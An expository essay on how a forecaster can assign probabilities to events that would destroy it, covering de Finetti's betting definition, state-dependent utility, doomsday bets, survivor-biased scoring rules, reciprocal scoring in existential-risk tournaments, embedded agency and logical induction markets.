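# Assigning probabilities to events that would end the forecasting agent itself

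## Prices, probabilities and forecasters that can be destroyed

When a forecaster is part of the world it forecasts, some of the events it forecasts can destroy it. For example, a person can estimate their chance of dying within the year, and a computer program can estimate the chance that its computer will burn out tonight. A *terminal event* is one after which the forecaster makes no more observations, forecasts or choices.

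Events that would destroy the forecaster are hard to fit into the usual accounts of what a probability is and what makes one good. Some accounts tie probability to betting, but a destroyed forecaster cannot collect on a bet. Another common test is whether about one in ten of the things a forecaster rates at 10% come true, but a forecaster's record can never include its own destruction. Still, it seems sensible to ask how likely such an event is, and an engineer standing next to the machine might answer without much trouble. The subject draws on the philosophy of probability, the mathematics of ideal learning agents and decision theory, and few authors have addressed it directly.

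### Probability as the price of a ticket

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. In the simple case, each person has one such price. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is very likely will pay nearly 1 for a ticket on rain, and someone who thinks it unlikely will pay only a little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* adds that the ticket should pay in units of utility (whatever the person values) rather than money, since an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.

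At price p, the buyer gains 1 − p if the claim is true and loses p if it is false. Someone who assigns the claim probability p therefore has an expected gain of p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0 from buying, and also 0 from selling.

A computer program can hold its beliefs in this form. In an *internal market*, simulated traders inside the program buy and sell tickets on claims, and the current price of a ticket is the program's probability for the claim. (Garrabrant and co-authors described a well-known design in 2016, the logical inductor, whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit.)

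Suppose a forecaster prices a ticket that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow at 0.60, prices a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't at 0.48, and will buy or sell at those prices. A bookmaker sells the forecaster both tickets for 1.08. Exactly one will pay, so the forecaster loses 0.08 whether or not it rains. If the two prices had added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets instead. A set of trades that loses money however the world turns out is a *Dutch book*, and prices that expose their owner to one are *incoherent*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that any prices that break the rules of probability allow a Dutch book. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that prices that obey the rules do not, at least with a finite number of bets.

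Coherence is a weak demand, though. Prices of 0.60 and 0.40 are coherent, and so are 0.01 and 0.99. The forecaster has to observe the weather to find out which pair is better. The guaranteed loss depends on *settlement*, when someone establishes whether a claim is true and pays the bets on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a "sure loss" has to mean a loss if people actually place and settle the bets.

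One reading of the argument doesn't require a real bookmaker and, according to the article, is close to what Frank Ramsey had in mind in the 1920s. On this reading, incoherent prices reveal a fault in how a person values options, whether or not anyone ever offers the trades. This suits a forecaster that might not survive to settle its bets. Its prices for "destroyed today" and "not destroyed today" should add up to 1 even though it could never collect on the destruction ticket.

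De Finetti required a bet to concern a well-defined *event*. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014) reconstruct this requirement in *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*. Neither side can know the answer yet, and both must agree in advance on the circumstances that would verify or disprove the event.

### A server that may fail

Suppose that a forecasting program runs on a single server, with no backup anywhere else. The server is either sound or faulty. A sound server never destroys the program. A faulty one has a 10% chance of destroying it on each day that the program reaches. The *hazard* is the probability that the forecaster perishes in the next period, given that it has survived so far, so the hazard is 0 on a sound server and 10% a day on a faulty one. At the start the odds are even. (Say the manufacturer has admitted to a defect in half the batch, and nobody can tell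 which half.) The probability that the program perishes on the first day is then

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05.

A ticket on destruction that day has a fair price of 0.05, and a ticket on survival has a fair price of 0.95.

The 10% in that sum is also a price, but for a slightly different ticket, called a *conditional bet*. A bet on A given E wins if both happen, loses if E happens without A, and is called off if E does not happen, in which case the buyer gets the money back. De Finetti used such bets to define conditional probability, as *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* recounts.

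Take the bet "the program perishes today, if the server is faulty". Two ordinary tickets are enough to build it:

- a ticket that pays 1 if the server is faulty and destroys the program today, which costs 0.05;
- a ticket that pays 0.10 if the server is sound, which costs half of 0.10, or 0.05.

The pair of tickets costs 0.10. If the server is faulty, the pair pays 1 if the program is destroyed and nothing if it survives. If the server is sound, the pair pays 0.10, which refunds the purchase price. In general, the first ticket costs P(A and E) and the refund ticket costs P(A given E) × P(not E), so together they cost P(A given E).

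A bet can also be conditional on the terminal event itself. For example, a bet that the server is faulty, conditional on it destroying the program today, has a fair price of 1, because a sound server never destroys anything. The program can calculate this price but will never see the bet win, because on every day it survives, the bet is called off and the money is returned.

### Collecting, observing and learning

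A bet on a terminal event can go wrong because nobody is left to collect the winnings, to see the outcome, or to learn from it. These problems usually occur together, and arguments about doomsday tend to conflate them, but each can occur without the others.

In July 1999, the month for which Nostradamus had supposedly predicted terror descending on the world, the British bookmaker William Hill was taking bets on the end of the world and letting customers choose their own odds, Rivers (1999) reported for CBS News in *Place Your Doomsday Bets*. The firm's spokesman, Graham Sharpe, was "pretty confident" that it would not have to pay the winners. One Londoner, Matthew Dumbrell, took odds of a million to one and planned to collect in heaven. William Hill could accept any odds because it did not expect to pay even if it lost.

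The list also offered odds of 5,000 to 1 on aliens taking over the world. Many people might survive such a takeover and revise their opinions about aliens, but be unable to collect on a bet because no betting shops were open.

A life insurance policy on oneself is in effect a ticket that pays out on one's own death, and insurers routinely pay such claims. The family receives the money and the insurer adds the death to the tables it uses to price later policies, but the policyholder, who paid the premiums, does not live to observe the outcome.

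A forecaster can sometimes observe the outcome and collect its winnings but be unable to learn from the experience. Suppose a program has forecast that the cooling on its server will fatally break down today, and it holds a ticket that pays if this happens. The cooling fails, and the program's sensor shows the temperature passing the point of no return. The program marks its forecast as correct and receives the winnings in its account. A second later the processor burns out and the log is destroyed. The program can't use the experience to improve its next forecast because it won't make another one.

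A forecast of an agent's destruction can still be scored if someone else survives. When one server dies, an engineer in the next building can confirm it, pay the program's owner and correct the estimate for the rest of the batch. Human extinction would leave nobody to do this. On Metaculus' public forecasting question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, 1,285 forecasters had a joint estimate of 1% in January 2025, and "no" is the only answer that anyone could be alive to score. *some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a half-joking comment from the site that advised entering the lowest probability allowed, because forecasters receive points only if humanity survives. The post suggests that at least some forecasters took such advice seriously or were flippant for other reasons. To the extent that forecasters followed the advice, the 1% reflects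 the scoring rule as well as the danger.

The XPT, a forecasting tournament, collected forecasts of existential risk from domain experts and from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on shorter-range questions. As a substitute for the missing outcome, it also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts, which the organisers could score without waiting for 2100. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, against 7% in the bottom fifth. Among the experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who predict their opponents well plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best. That may be true, but the score measures knowledge of other people's opinions, so it would not reveal an error shared by the whole field.

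Sometimes only one of two possible outcomes can be observed, even when no one is in danger. Flaminio and colleagues consider a bet that a certain computation will eventually stop. Both bettors will see it if the computation stops, but Flaminio and colleagues treat its running forever as something the bettors can't learn, since no general method can establish it. Because only one outcome can be observed, the claim does not count as an event in de Finetti's sense. The program on the server has the opposite limitation, since each day it can observe that it is still running but never that it has been destroyed. Their definition seems to imply, though they don't discuss this case, that "the server destroys the program today" is not an event for the program, although it is one for the engineer in the next building.

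### Outside the world and inside it

None of this is a problem for a forecaster outside the world it forecasts, and much of the theory of rational agents describes such forecasters. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. If the game kills his character, Alexei survives to read "game over" on the screen, settle any bets and play better next time.

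Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. An *embedded agent* like Emmy has no clearly defined input and output channels, is smaller than its world, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it. Demski and Garrabrant focus mostly on the puzzles this creates for choice, self-knowledge and self-improvement. But because Emmy is made of ordinary parts, whatever breaks such parts elsewhere can also break her.

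The standard formal model of Alexei is AIXI, an uncomputable ideal agent due to Marcus Hutter. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) also compare AIXI to a video-game player, meaning that nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. They then examine the most direct repair, in which the agent predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations. In a toy world where every observation simply copies the agent's last action, some sequences of actions prevent the repaired agent from ever settling on this copying rule. The agent itself might never produce these worst-case sequences, and after a rescaling of its probabilities it does learn any deterministic world of the kind they study.

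*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further by giving agents beliefs about whole universes that contain them. These agents predict their own next action along with the next observation. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the predictions converge on the true probabilities. The main application is cooperation, where an agent playing against an exact copy of itself can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Because the hypotheses describe universes that contain the agent, they can presumably include the failure of the agent's own hardware. Alexei has no way to express such a thought about himself.

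The program on the server is physically embedded, whatever its designers intended, but its beliefs may still be of Alexei's kind. If its hypotheses cover only the stream of readings that reaches it, and all of them assume that another reading will follow, then it has no claim to which it can assign the probability 0.05. If it can also assign probabilities to claims about hardware, it can treat its own server as one more machine from the batch. It can then use the manufacturer's defect notice and the failure records of neighbouring machines to estimate its own chance of failing, even if it has never failed before.

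## Why a bet on one's own end does not reveal its probability

De Finetti's definition of probability works only if a unit of winnings is worth the same to the bettor whether or not the event happens. This is roughly true for a bet on tomorrow's weather. But someone who wins a bet on their own death, or on the end of the world, may have no use for the money, so they will pay less for the bet than the probability they assign to the event would suggest.

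### How the value of money changes the price

Suppose a bettor gives an event probability p, and an extra dollar is worth m times as much to them if the event happens as if it does not. They pay a price q for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. If it happens they gain 1 − q dollars, each worth m, and if it doesn't they lose q dollars, each worth 1. The most they will pay is the price at which these balance:

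pm(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, so q = pm / (pm + 1 − p).

When m is 1, the price equals the probability. With p = 20% and m = 0.1, the price is 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%. With m = 0 the price is 0 for any p below 1. (The stakes have to be small, or winning and losing would themselves change what a dollar is worth.)

In terms of odds, the formula becomes q/(1 − q) = m × p/(1 − p). A person's betting odds are the odds they believe in multiplied by m, and an observer sees only the product. A price of 2.4% could come from someone who thinks the event is 2.4% likely and values money equally whether or not it happens (m = 1), but also from someone with p = 20% and m = 0.1, or p = 71% and m = 0.01.

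Each of these people would pay (1 − p)/(pm + 1 − p) for the opposite ticket. Each person's two prices therefore add up to 1, so a bookmaker can't make a Dutch book against them.

### The man who bets on his wife's operation

Economists call this problem *state-dependent utility*, because the value of a payment depends on the state of the world in which it arrives. Leonard Savage, a statistician, showed in 1954 how to derive a person's probabilities from their choices between bets. The best-known objection is the game theorist Robert Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), which gives the example of a man whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her.

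Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, calls the man Mr. Smith and considers several ways he might react to his wife's death. Suppose he thinks the operation is as likely to fail as to succeed. A "downhearted" Mr. Smith would carry on after her death but enjoy everything half as much, so m is 1/2 and he would pay only 1/3 for a ticket on failure. For a "devastated" Mr. Smith, nothing would matter after her death, so he would pay nothing for the ticket, and Savage's method would imply that he is certain she will live. Both versions of Mr. Smith satisfy all of Savage's conditions for rational choice, so their bets give no sign that the inferred probabilities are wrong.

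A "cautious" Mr. Smith is easier to detect. He would value x dollars at √x instead of x if his wife died, and he thinks she has a 50% chance of dying. For a $100 prize, he would rather bet on an event with a 10% chance that can occur only if she lives than on her death, since 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × √100. For a $9 prize, he would rather bet on her death, since 0.5 × √9 is more than 0.1 × 9. His choices imply different beliefs at different stakes, which violates one of Savage's conditions.

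Savage replied that the prizes needed a better description. Mr. Smith is choosing between outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded", whose value doesn't vary. Baccelli objects that Savage's method would then require Mr. Smith to rank impossible options, including one that delivers "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails.

Baccelli doesn't discuss bets on the bettor's own death, but the case of the devastated husband seems to be the right model for them. If nobody else will receive the winnings, m is 0.

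### Whether choices can fix a probability at all

The difficulty arises even when grief plays no part. Suppose a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 200 yen next year, and a trader is indifferent between receiving one dollar in the first case and one dollar in the second. If a dollar has the same value to the trader in both cases, the trader thinks them equally likely. But the trader is also choosing between 100 yen in the first case and 200 yen in the second, so if a yen has the same value in both, the trader thinks the first case twice as likely. The trader's choices are consistent with either assumption. Baccelli credits Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) and Edi Karni (1996) with discussing this wider problem, which affects even people who satisfy all of Savage's conditions.

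Karni spent much of his career looking for ways around this problem. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler accepted that a person's choices are consistent with many probabilities and gave an economic reason for choosing one. In another of their methods, which Baccelli examines in detail, Mr. Smith also ranks imaginary lotteries with stated odds, such as a 30% chance of "she lives and you have $50" and a 70% chance of "she dies and you have $100". Because the odds are given, his own opinion of the operation doesn't affect his rankings, which show how much money is worth to him in each case. His probability can then be worked out from his real bets. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) confirms that a developed version of this system gives a unique probability, whereas a related system depends on an arbitrary starting assumption.

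However, nobody can really offer Mr. Smith these lotteries, because he can't choose his wife's chances of survival. Baccelli thinks any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices in this way. This method can show that the devastated husband refuses the bet because he wouldn't care about the money if she died, not because he is sure she will live, but it can't show how likely he thinks her death is.

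Drèze, an economist who had worked on the problem since the 1950s, showed in 2018 that ordinary choices can sometimes reveal a person's probabilities. A sailor is about to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm builds. The sailor could take on a volunteer crew, which lowers the risk of losing the mast, or wait for tomorrow's forecast. Drèze assumes that either step changes the probabilities of the outcomes but not the value of money in each one. An observer can then separate the probabilities from the value of money by seeing how the sailor's bets change. The method needs enough actions and forecasts to shift the probability of every outcome, and bets that would improve every outcome by the same amount. Drèze doesn't consider the case in which money is worth nothing to the bettor after death (m = 0), but it seems to defeat the method, because no payment would improve the outcome in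 which the bettor dies.

Choices between dangers may reveal this probability better than bets do. Suppose the program on the server wants to survive and can remove one of two risks today, either the failure of its server or a separate fault with a known 3% chance of destroying it. Either would end the program in the same way, so the value it places on survival doesn't affect which one it should remove. If it chooses to remove the server risk, it must think that risk is above 3%, and further choices could narrow down its estimate. This is an inference from expected-utility theory, and it helps only with dangers the chooser can remove.

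### Probability without a bet

One can also deny that probability has to be defined by betting. Baccelli's argument assumes that Mr. Smith has an opinion about the operation, but one that can't be read from his bets. In Baccelli's telling, he might be a surgeon who knows the procedure. His wife could ask him whether her death is more or less likely than drawing a red ball from an urn in which half the balls are red. Some theorists of probability, including Bernard Koopman and I. J. Good, started from such comparisons, which involve no money.

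The 0.05 probability for the program on the server came from the share of faulty machines and the rate at which they fail, so it didn't depend on a bet either. On this view, a betting price is a way to measure belief, and it gives too low a probability when the winnings would be worth little to the bettor.

Defenders of betting reply that stating a probability commits a person to nothing. Economists prefer to infer beliefs from choices partly to make sure they have found the beliefs people act on. Even an honest person may not think hard about a question if nothing depends on the answer. (Simulated traders in an internal market differ because they have no use for their winnings outside it.) The repairs below are meant to keep the incentive while removing the distortion.

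### Naming a beneficiary

The simplest fix is to pay someone who outlives the bettor, as life insurance does. In the formula, m then measures how much the bettor values a dollar paid to the beneficiary, and it can be greater than 1. A parent whose family would badly need the money might have m = 3, and would pay 2.9% of the payout for a ticket on a 1% risk of death.

Paying a beneficiary also creates a reason to interfere with the outcome. Baccelli borrows an example from Drèze in which an archer would receive $100 for missing a target and so may miss on purpose. Naming a beneficiary doesn't help with a bet on human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect.

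### Paying in advance

*Betting on bad futures* describes a bet that the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012. The person who expects the world to end gets money now and pays back more if it doesn't end, so both payments happen while people can still use money.

The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity, made such a bet in January 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI with goals hostile or indifferent to ours hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan says the world hasn't ended if biological humans are still on its surface.

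If r is the yearly interest rate after inflation and T the number of years, Yudkowsky gains on average when

100 > (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)^T, or p > 1 − (1 + r)^T / 2.

Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn made a similar bet in 2024, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Grilo sent 10,000 euros to PauseAI, a campaign that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay 20,000 euros, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. The table gives the probability of doom above which each bet favours the pessimist, assuming terms of 13 years and three and a half years.

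| Interest rate after inflation | Caplan–Yudkowsky | Grilo–Colbourn |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 41% |
| 10% | any probability | 30% |
| 15% | any probability | 18% |

For someone who would otherwise borrow at more than about 5.5%, Yudkowsky's side of the deal is a cheap loan, worth taking even if they saw no danger. One participant in the discussion of the Grilo–Colbourn bet could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest, with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15%. Those rates include inflation, so the comparable figures in the table would be somewhat lower. Colbourn later accepted a bet with Caplan for $250 up front against $500 in 2030. This was a more expensive loan than Yudkowsky's because the amount owed doubled over fewer years.

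The bets also only set limits on each bettor's probability. Grilo put the annual risk of extinction at about one in ten million, while Colbourn thought that human-level AI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom. A sceptic who put the risk at 10% and a pessimist who put it at 60% would have accepted the same terms.

The pessimist benefits from the money only by spending it. If Yudkowsky had kept the $100 in a bank account to help with the repayment, he would have gained nothing by being right. But a pessimist who has spent the money may be unable to pay. If Caplan thought there was a 10% chance that Yudkowsky would default, at 2% interest he should accept the bet only if he put the probability of doom below 28%, instead of 35% with no risk of default. Here too the terms reveal a product, this time the chance that the world survives multiplied by the chance that the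 debtor pays.

People may also want the bet for other reasons. Colbourn argued that $10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do more good than $19,000 at the end of 2027, and someone who believes this might take the deal even if they assign a much lower probability to doom. In the comments on the bet, he said that its value as a signal also mattered and that a smaller sum would not have had the same impact.

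### Betting on an earlier event

A bet can instead concern an event that happens while the bettors are still alive. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records one such bet. In August 2026, William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033.

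At face value, they should accept if they think this is at least 20% likely. But money may well be worth less to them in a country that has just become much richer. If a dollar would be worth half as much to them then, their break-even probability is a third by the price formula. So state-dependent utility can distort the probability inferred from a bet even when both sides survive.

Growth and extinction are different outcomes, so a forecaster still has to say how one bears on the other. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

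Suppose both sides give such an event a 40% chance, and neither expects a catastrophe without it. If one side thinks a catastrophe would follow half the time and the other thinks it would follow 0.3% of the time, their totals are 20% and 0.12%. (These inputs are invented to match the two totals.) Their forecasts of the earlier event would score the same, because they disagree only about what happens afterwards.

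### Scores that only survivors receive

Forecasting contests usually replace bets with scores. A *scoring rule* gives a forecaster a number that depends on the probability they reported and what happened. The rule is *proper* if forecasters expect no other report to score better than the probability they believe, and *strictly proper* if they expect every other report to score worse.

The logarithmic rule, for example, gives ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, where q is the reported probability. Someone who believes p expects a score of

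p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is highest when q = p.

If the forecaster receives a score only when the event doesn't happen, the first term disappears, leaving (1 − p) ln(1 − q). This is highest at q = 0, whatever p is. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% expects a score of −0.18 from reporting it honestly and 0 from reporting 0%. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks an adviser how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. If the adviser gets paid at the end of the quarter, and only if the firm still exists, the adviser does best to answer zero. Lehmann notes that experts on global catastrophes have much the same problem.

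A missing score doesn't weaken the incentive to forecast honestly if its chance of being missing doesn't depend on the answer. In Lehmann's example, forecasters predict the results of ten studies, and someone will repeat only one. They should still be honest about all ten, because the chance that a study goes unchecked lowers the expected score of every possible forecast in the same proportion. Terminal events don't meet this condition, because the scorer is gone if the event happens.

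In intermediate cases, the forecaster has probability a of receiving a score if the event happens and probability b if it doesn't. The best report is then pa / (pa + (1 − p)b), which is the price formula with a/b in place of m. A forecaster who believes the event has a 20% chance, and who is ten times as likely to receive a score if it doesn't happen, should report about 2.4%.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

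If nobody can wait for the outcome, the organiser can compare forecasts with other forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which skilled forecasters work in separate groups and each tries to predict the median forecast of another group. The organiser can pay them as soon as the forecasts are in, so the prize is worth the same however likely the catastrophe is.

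Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can settle on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful work, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. If the others know that at least one of them, say Anna, always does the careful work, and all three expect such work to lead to the same number, then 500 million is the only stable agreement.

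A forecaster also has a reason to ignore information that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an article that the forecaster has read, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

They tested the method on ordinary questions with known answers. According to Lehmann, 1,284 people recruited online did ten forecasting tasks. Those scored reciprocally were about as accurate as those scored on the real outcomes, and both groups beat people with no incentive for accuracy. Lehmann points out that participants were predicting the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters, whom they may have trusted to be close to the truth. Two equally skilled groups predicting each other might behave differently. In an earlier experiment by Gao and colleagues on a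 related method, participants played repeatedly and learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, while people paid a flat fee were more truthful.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, apply the idea to a market. Traders arrive one at a time, see the earlier forecasts and report their own. After each report the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few traders receive a flat fee, and the final forecast determines what everyone else gets. If that forecast is r, a trader who moved the market from q₀ to q₁ receives

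r ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)).

A trader who raises the forecast from 10% to 20% therefore earns about 0.085 if the market ends at 25%, and loses about 0.077 if it ends at 5%.

The final trader has seen everyone's forecasts, so the final forecast stands in for the truth. Earlier traders might try to mislead the final trader, but they have little influence if enough others trade in between. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Everyone could instead repeat the same number regardless of what they know, but they would earn nothing.

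The proof assumes that traders start from the same prior beliefs and differ only in the information they receive, and that each trader's information is independent of the others' given the truth. These assumptions seem strong for a terminal event, since people who disagree about extinction often have much the same evidence and weigh it differently. The paper contains no experiment and calls for empirical tests.

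### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues for using reciprocal scoring on extinction questions, where feedback is slow and good substitutes for the outcome are hard to find. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) used the method that year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part between June and October. They answered questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

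The hope was that experts and superforecasters would converge if they worked in teams with money at stake, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reported that they mostly didn't. Longterm Wiki gives median probabilities of AI-caused extinction by 2100 of 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Reciprocal scoring can't close such a gap by itself, because a participant who correctly predicts both groups' medians gets the full score for both, whichever is nearer the truth.

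By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These questions covered topics including renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks. Overall, the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well, so the results give little reason to trust one group's extinction estimates over the other's.

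The experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did. According to Longterm Wiki, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, while the superforecasters had given 9.7%. This weakens the superforecasters' lower estimate of extinction risk to the extent that it relied on slow AI progress. A superforecaster who expected AI to be harmless however fast it improved would have no reason to revise their estimate.

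## How logical induction forms beliefs by running a market

The simulated traders in an internal market have no use for money outside it, so the distortion that affects human bettors does not arise. It matters instead how the market values a ticket on a claim that hasn't settled yet or never will.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) gave the best-known answer, although their subject was mathematics. They wanted a program that could put a probability on a claim such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" before it had computed the digit. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of doubt. A coherent forecaster can't give a claim a lower probability than something it follows from, and every mathematical truth follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim about the digit is true, the forecaster has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A bookmaker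 who had computed the digit could make a Dutch book against anyone less certain.

Garrabrant and his co-authors therefore required the prices to withstand only the bookmakers that a reasonably fast computer program could imitate, not every possible bookmaker.

### The list of facts and the worlds it leaves open

The market settles its claims against a *deductive process*, a program that outputs a finite list of sentences each day and never removes one. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. The definition also allows reports of observations, as long as some program could generate them.

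A *world* assigns true or false to every sentence in the language. It is *plausible* on day n if it makes everything on that day's list true and handles "and", "or" and "not" correctly. These are the only requirements, so a plausible world can make both "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" true until the list contains enough to rule that out. A program can check this weak kind of consistency for any finite set of sentences, but no program can check full logical consistency in general.

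As the list grows, it rules out more worlds. But if the process never proves or refutes a claim, that claim will be true in some plausible worlds and false in others on every day the market runs.

### Traders and why they must react smoothly

A *share* in a claim is a ticket on it. Each day a trader produces a strategy, which covers finitely many claims and gives a formula for how many shares of each to buy or sell. The formulas can use every price up to and including that day's.

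A trader can make money from a claim without estimating how likely it is to be true. For example, a trader might compare the claim's price with the price of its double negation, "it is not the case that the claim is false". The two must have the same truth value, so the trader buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, in proportion to the price gap. It profits whenever the prices differ, whatever the claim is about.

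The formulas have to be *continuous*, meaning that a small enough change in the prices changes the order as little as one likes. Without this rule, some claims would have no workable price. One example is the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 0.50". If its price is below 0.50, the sentence is true and a share is worth 1; otherwise it is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that bought one share below 0.50 and sold one share otherwise would make money at every price. A continuous trader can't jump from buying to selling, so there has to be a price in between at which it does neither.

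### Finding the day's prices

Suppose there is only one claim and two traders. At price p, one trader orders 2 × (0.7 − p) shares and the other orders 4 × (0.4 − p), where a negative order is a sale. Together they order 3 − 6p shares, which is zero at p = 0.5. At that price the first trader buys 0.4 of a share and the second sells the same amount.

With many claims the problem is harder, because an order for one claim can depend on the prices of all the others. The proof that suitable prices exist uses a rule for adjusting them:

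new price = old price + total order, cut off at 0 and 1.

The rule raises the price of anything the traders want to buy and lowers the price of anything they want to sell. The orders vary continuously with the prices, so the rule does too, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, the traders as a group buy a claim only if its price is 1 and sell one only if its price is 0. Nobody can profit by paying 1 for a share or giving one away, so the group gains nothing in any world.

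Brouwer's theorem doesn't give the prices, and they may not be fractions a computer can write down. The algorithm therefore tries one list of fractional prices after another until it finds one at which the traders' combined gain on day n is at most 1/2ⁿ in every world. These gains add up to at most 1 over the life of the market.

### Pooling the traders

This procedure limits the gains of any trader, or group of traders, given to it as input. Because there are infinitely many traders to guard against, the algorithm combines them all into one large trading firm.

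The firm lists traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. If a program runs over its limit, the firm treats it as making no trade that day. The firm uses only the first trader on day 1, the first two on day 2, and so on. It runs a version of each trader for each budget of 1, 2, 3 and upwards, and multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 1/2^(k+b).

The firm enforces a budget of b by scaling down any order that could leave the trader with a loss of more than b in some plausible world. If the trader has already lost its whole budget in some plausible world, the trader stops trading. An unsettled share counts at its worst plausible value, so a share that cost 0.30 uses 0.30 of the budget until the list of facts rules out the worlds in which it is worthless. A trader that has made a profit in every plausible world can place larger orders than before.

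Even if every trader loses everything, the weights limit the firm's loss to 2. If the fifth trader on the list could make unlimited gains without ever losing as much as 3, its version with a budget of 3 would make the same trades from the fifth day on, at a weight of 1/256. The firm would then make unlimited gains too, because 1/256 of an unlimited gain is still unlimited and the rest of the firm can lose at most 2. But the daily prices limit the firm's total gain to 1, so no trader on the list can make unlimited gains while limiting its losses.

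### What it means to exploit the market

The criterion depends on a trader's *net worth*, which is its cash plus the value of its shares. In a given world, a share is worth 1 if its claim is true and 0 if it is false. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, considered across every day n and every world plausible on day n, is bounded below but not above, so that its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not.

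A market is a *logical inductor* over a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if it can write its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says the condition is that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit. It suggests that a program playing a game against another program could, while still searching for a proof, use the market's prices to estimate whether its opponent will cooperate.

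A trader can profit in this market without being paid. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two claims that the axioms can't prove individually, though they do prove that at least one is true. A trader buys ten shares of one at 0.20 and ten of the other at 0.30, for a total of 5. Once the proof that at least one is true appears on the list, the shares are together worth at least 10 in every plausible world, so the trader is ahead by at least 5 even though neither claim will ever settle.

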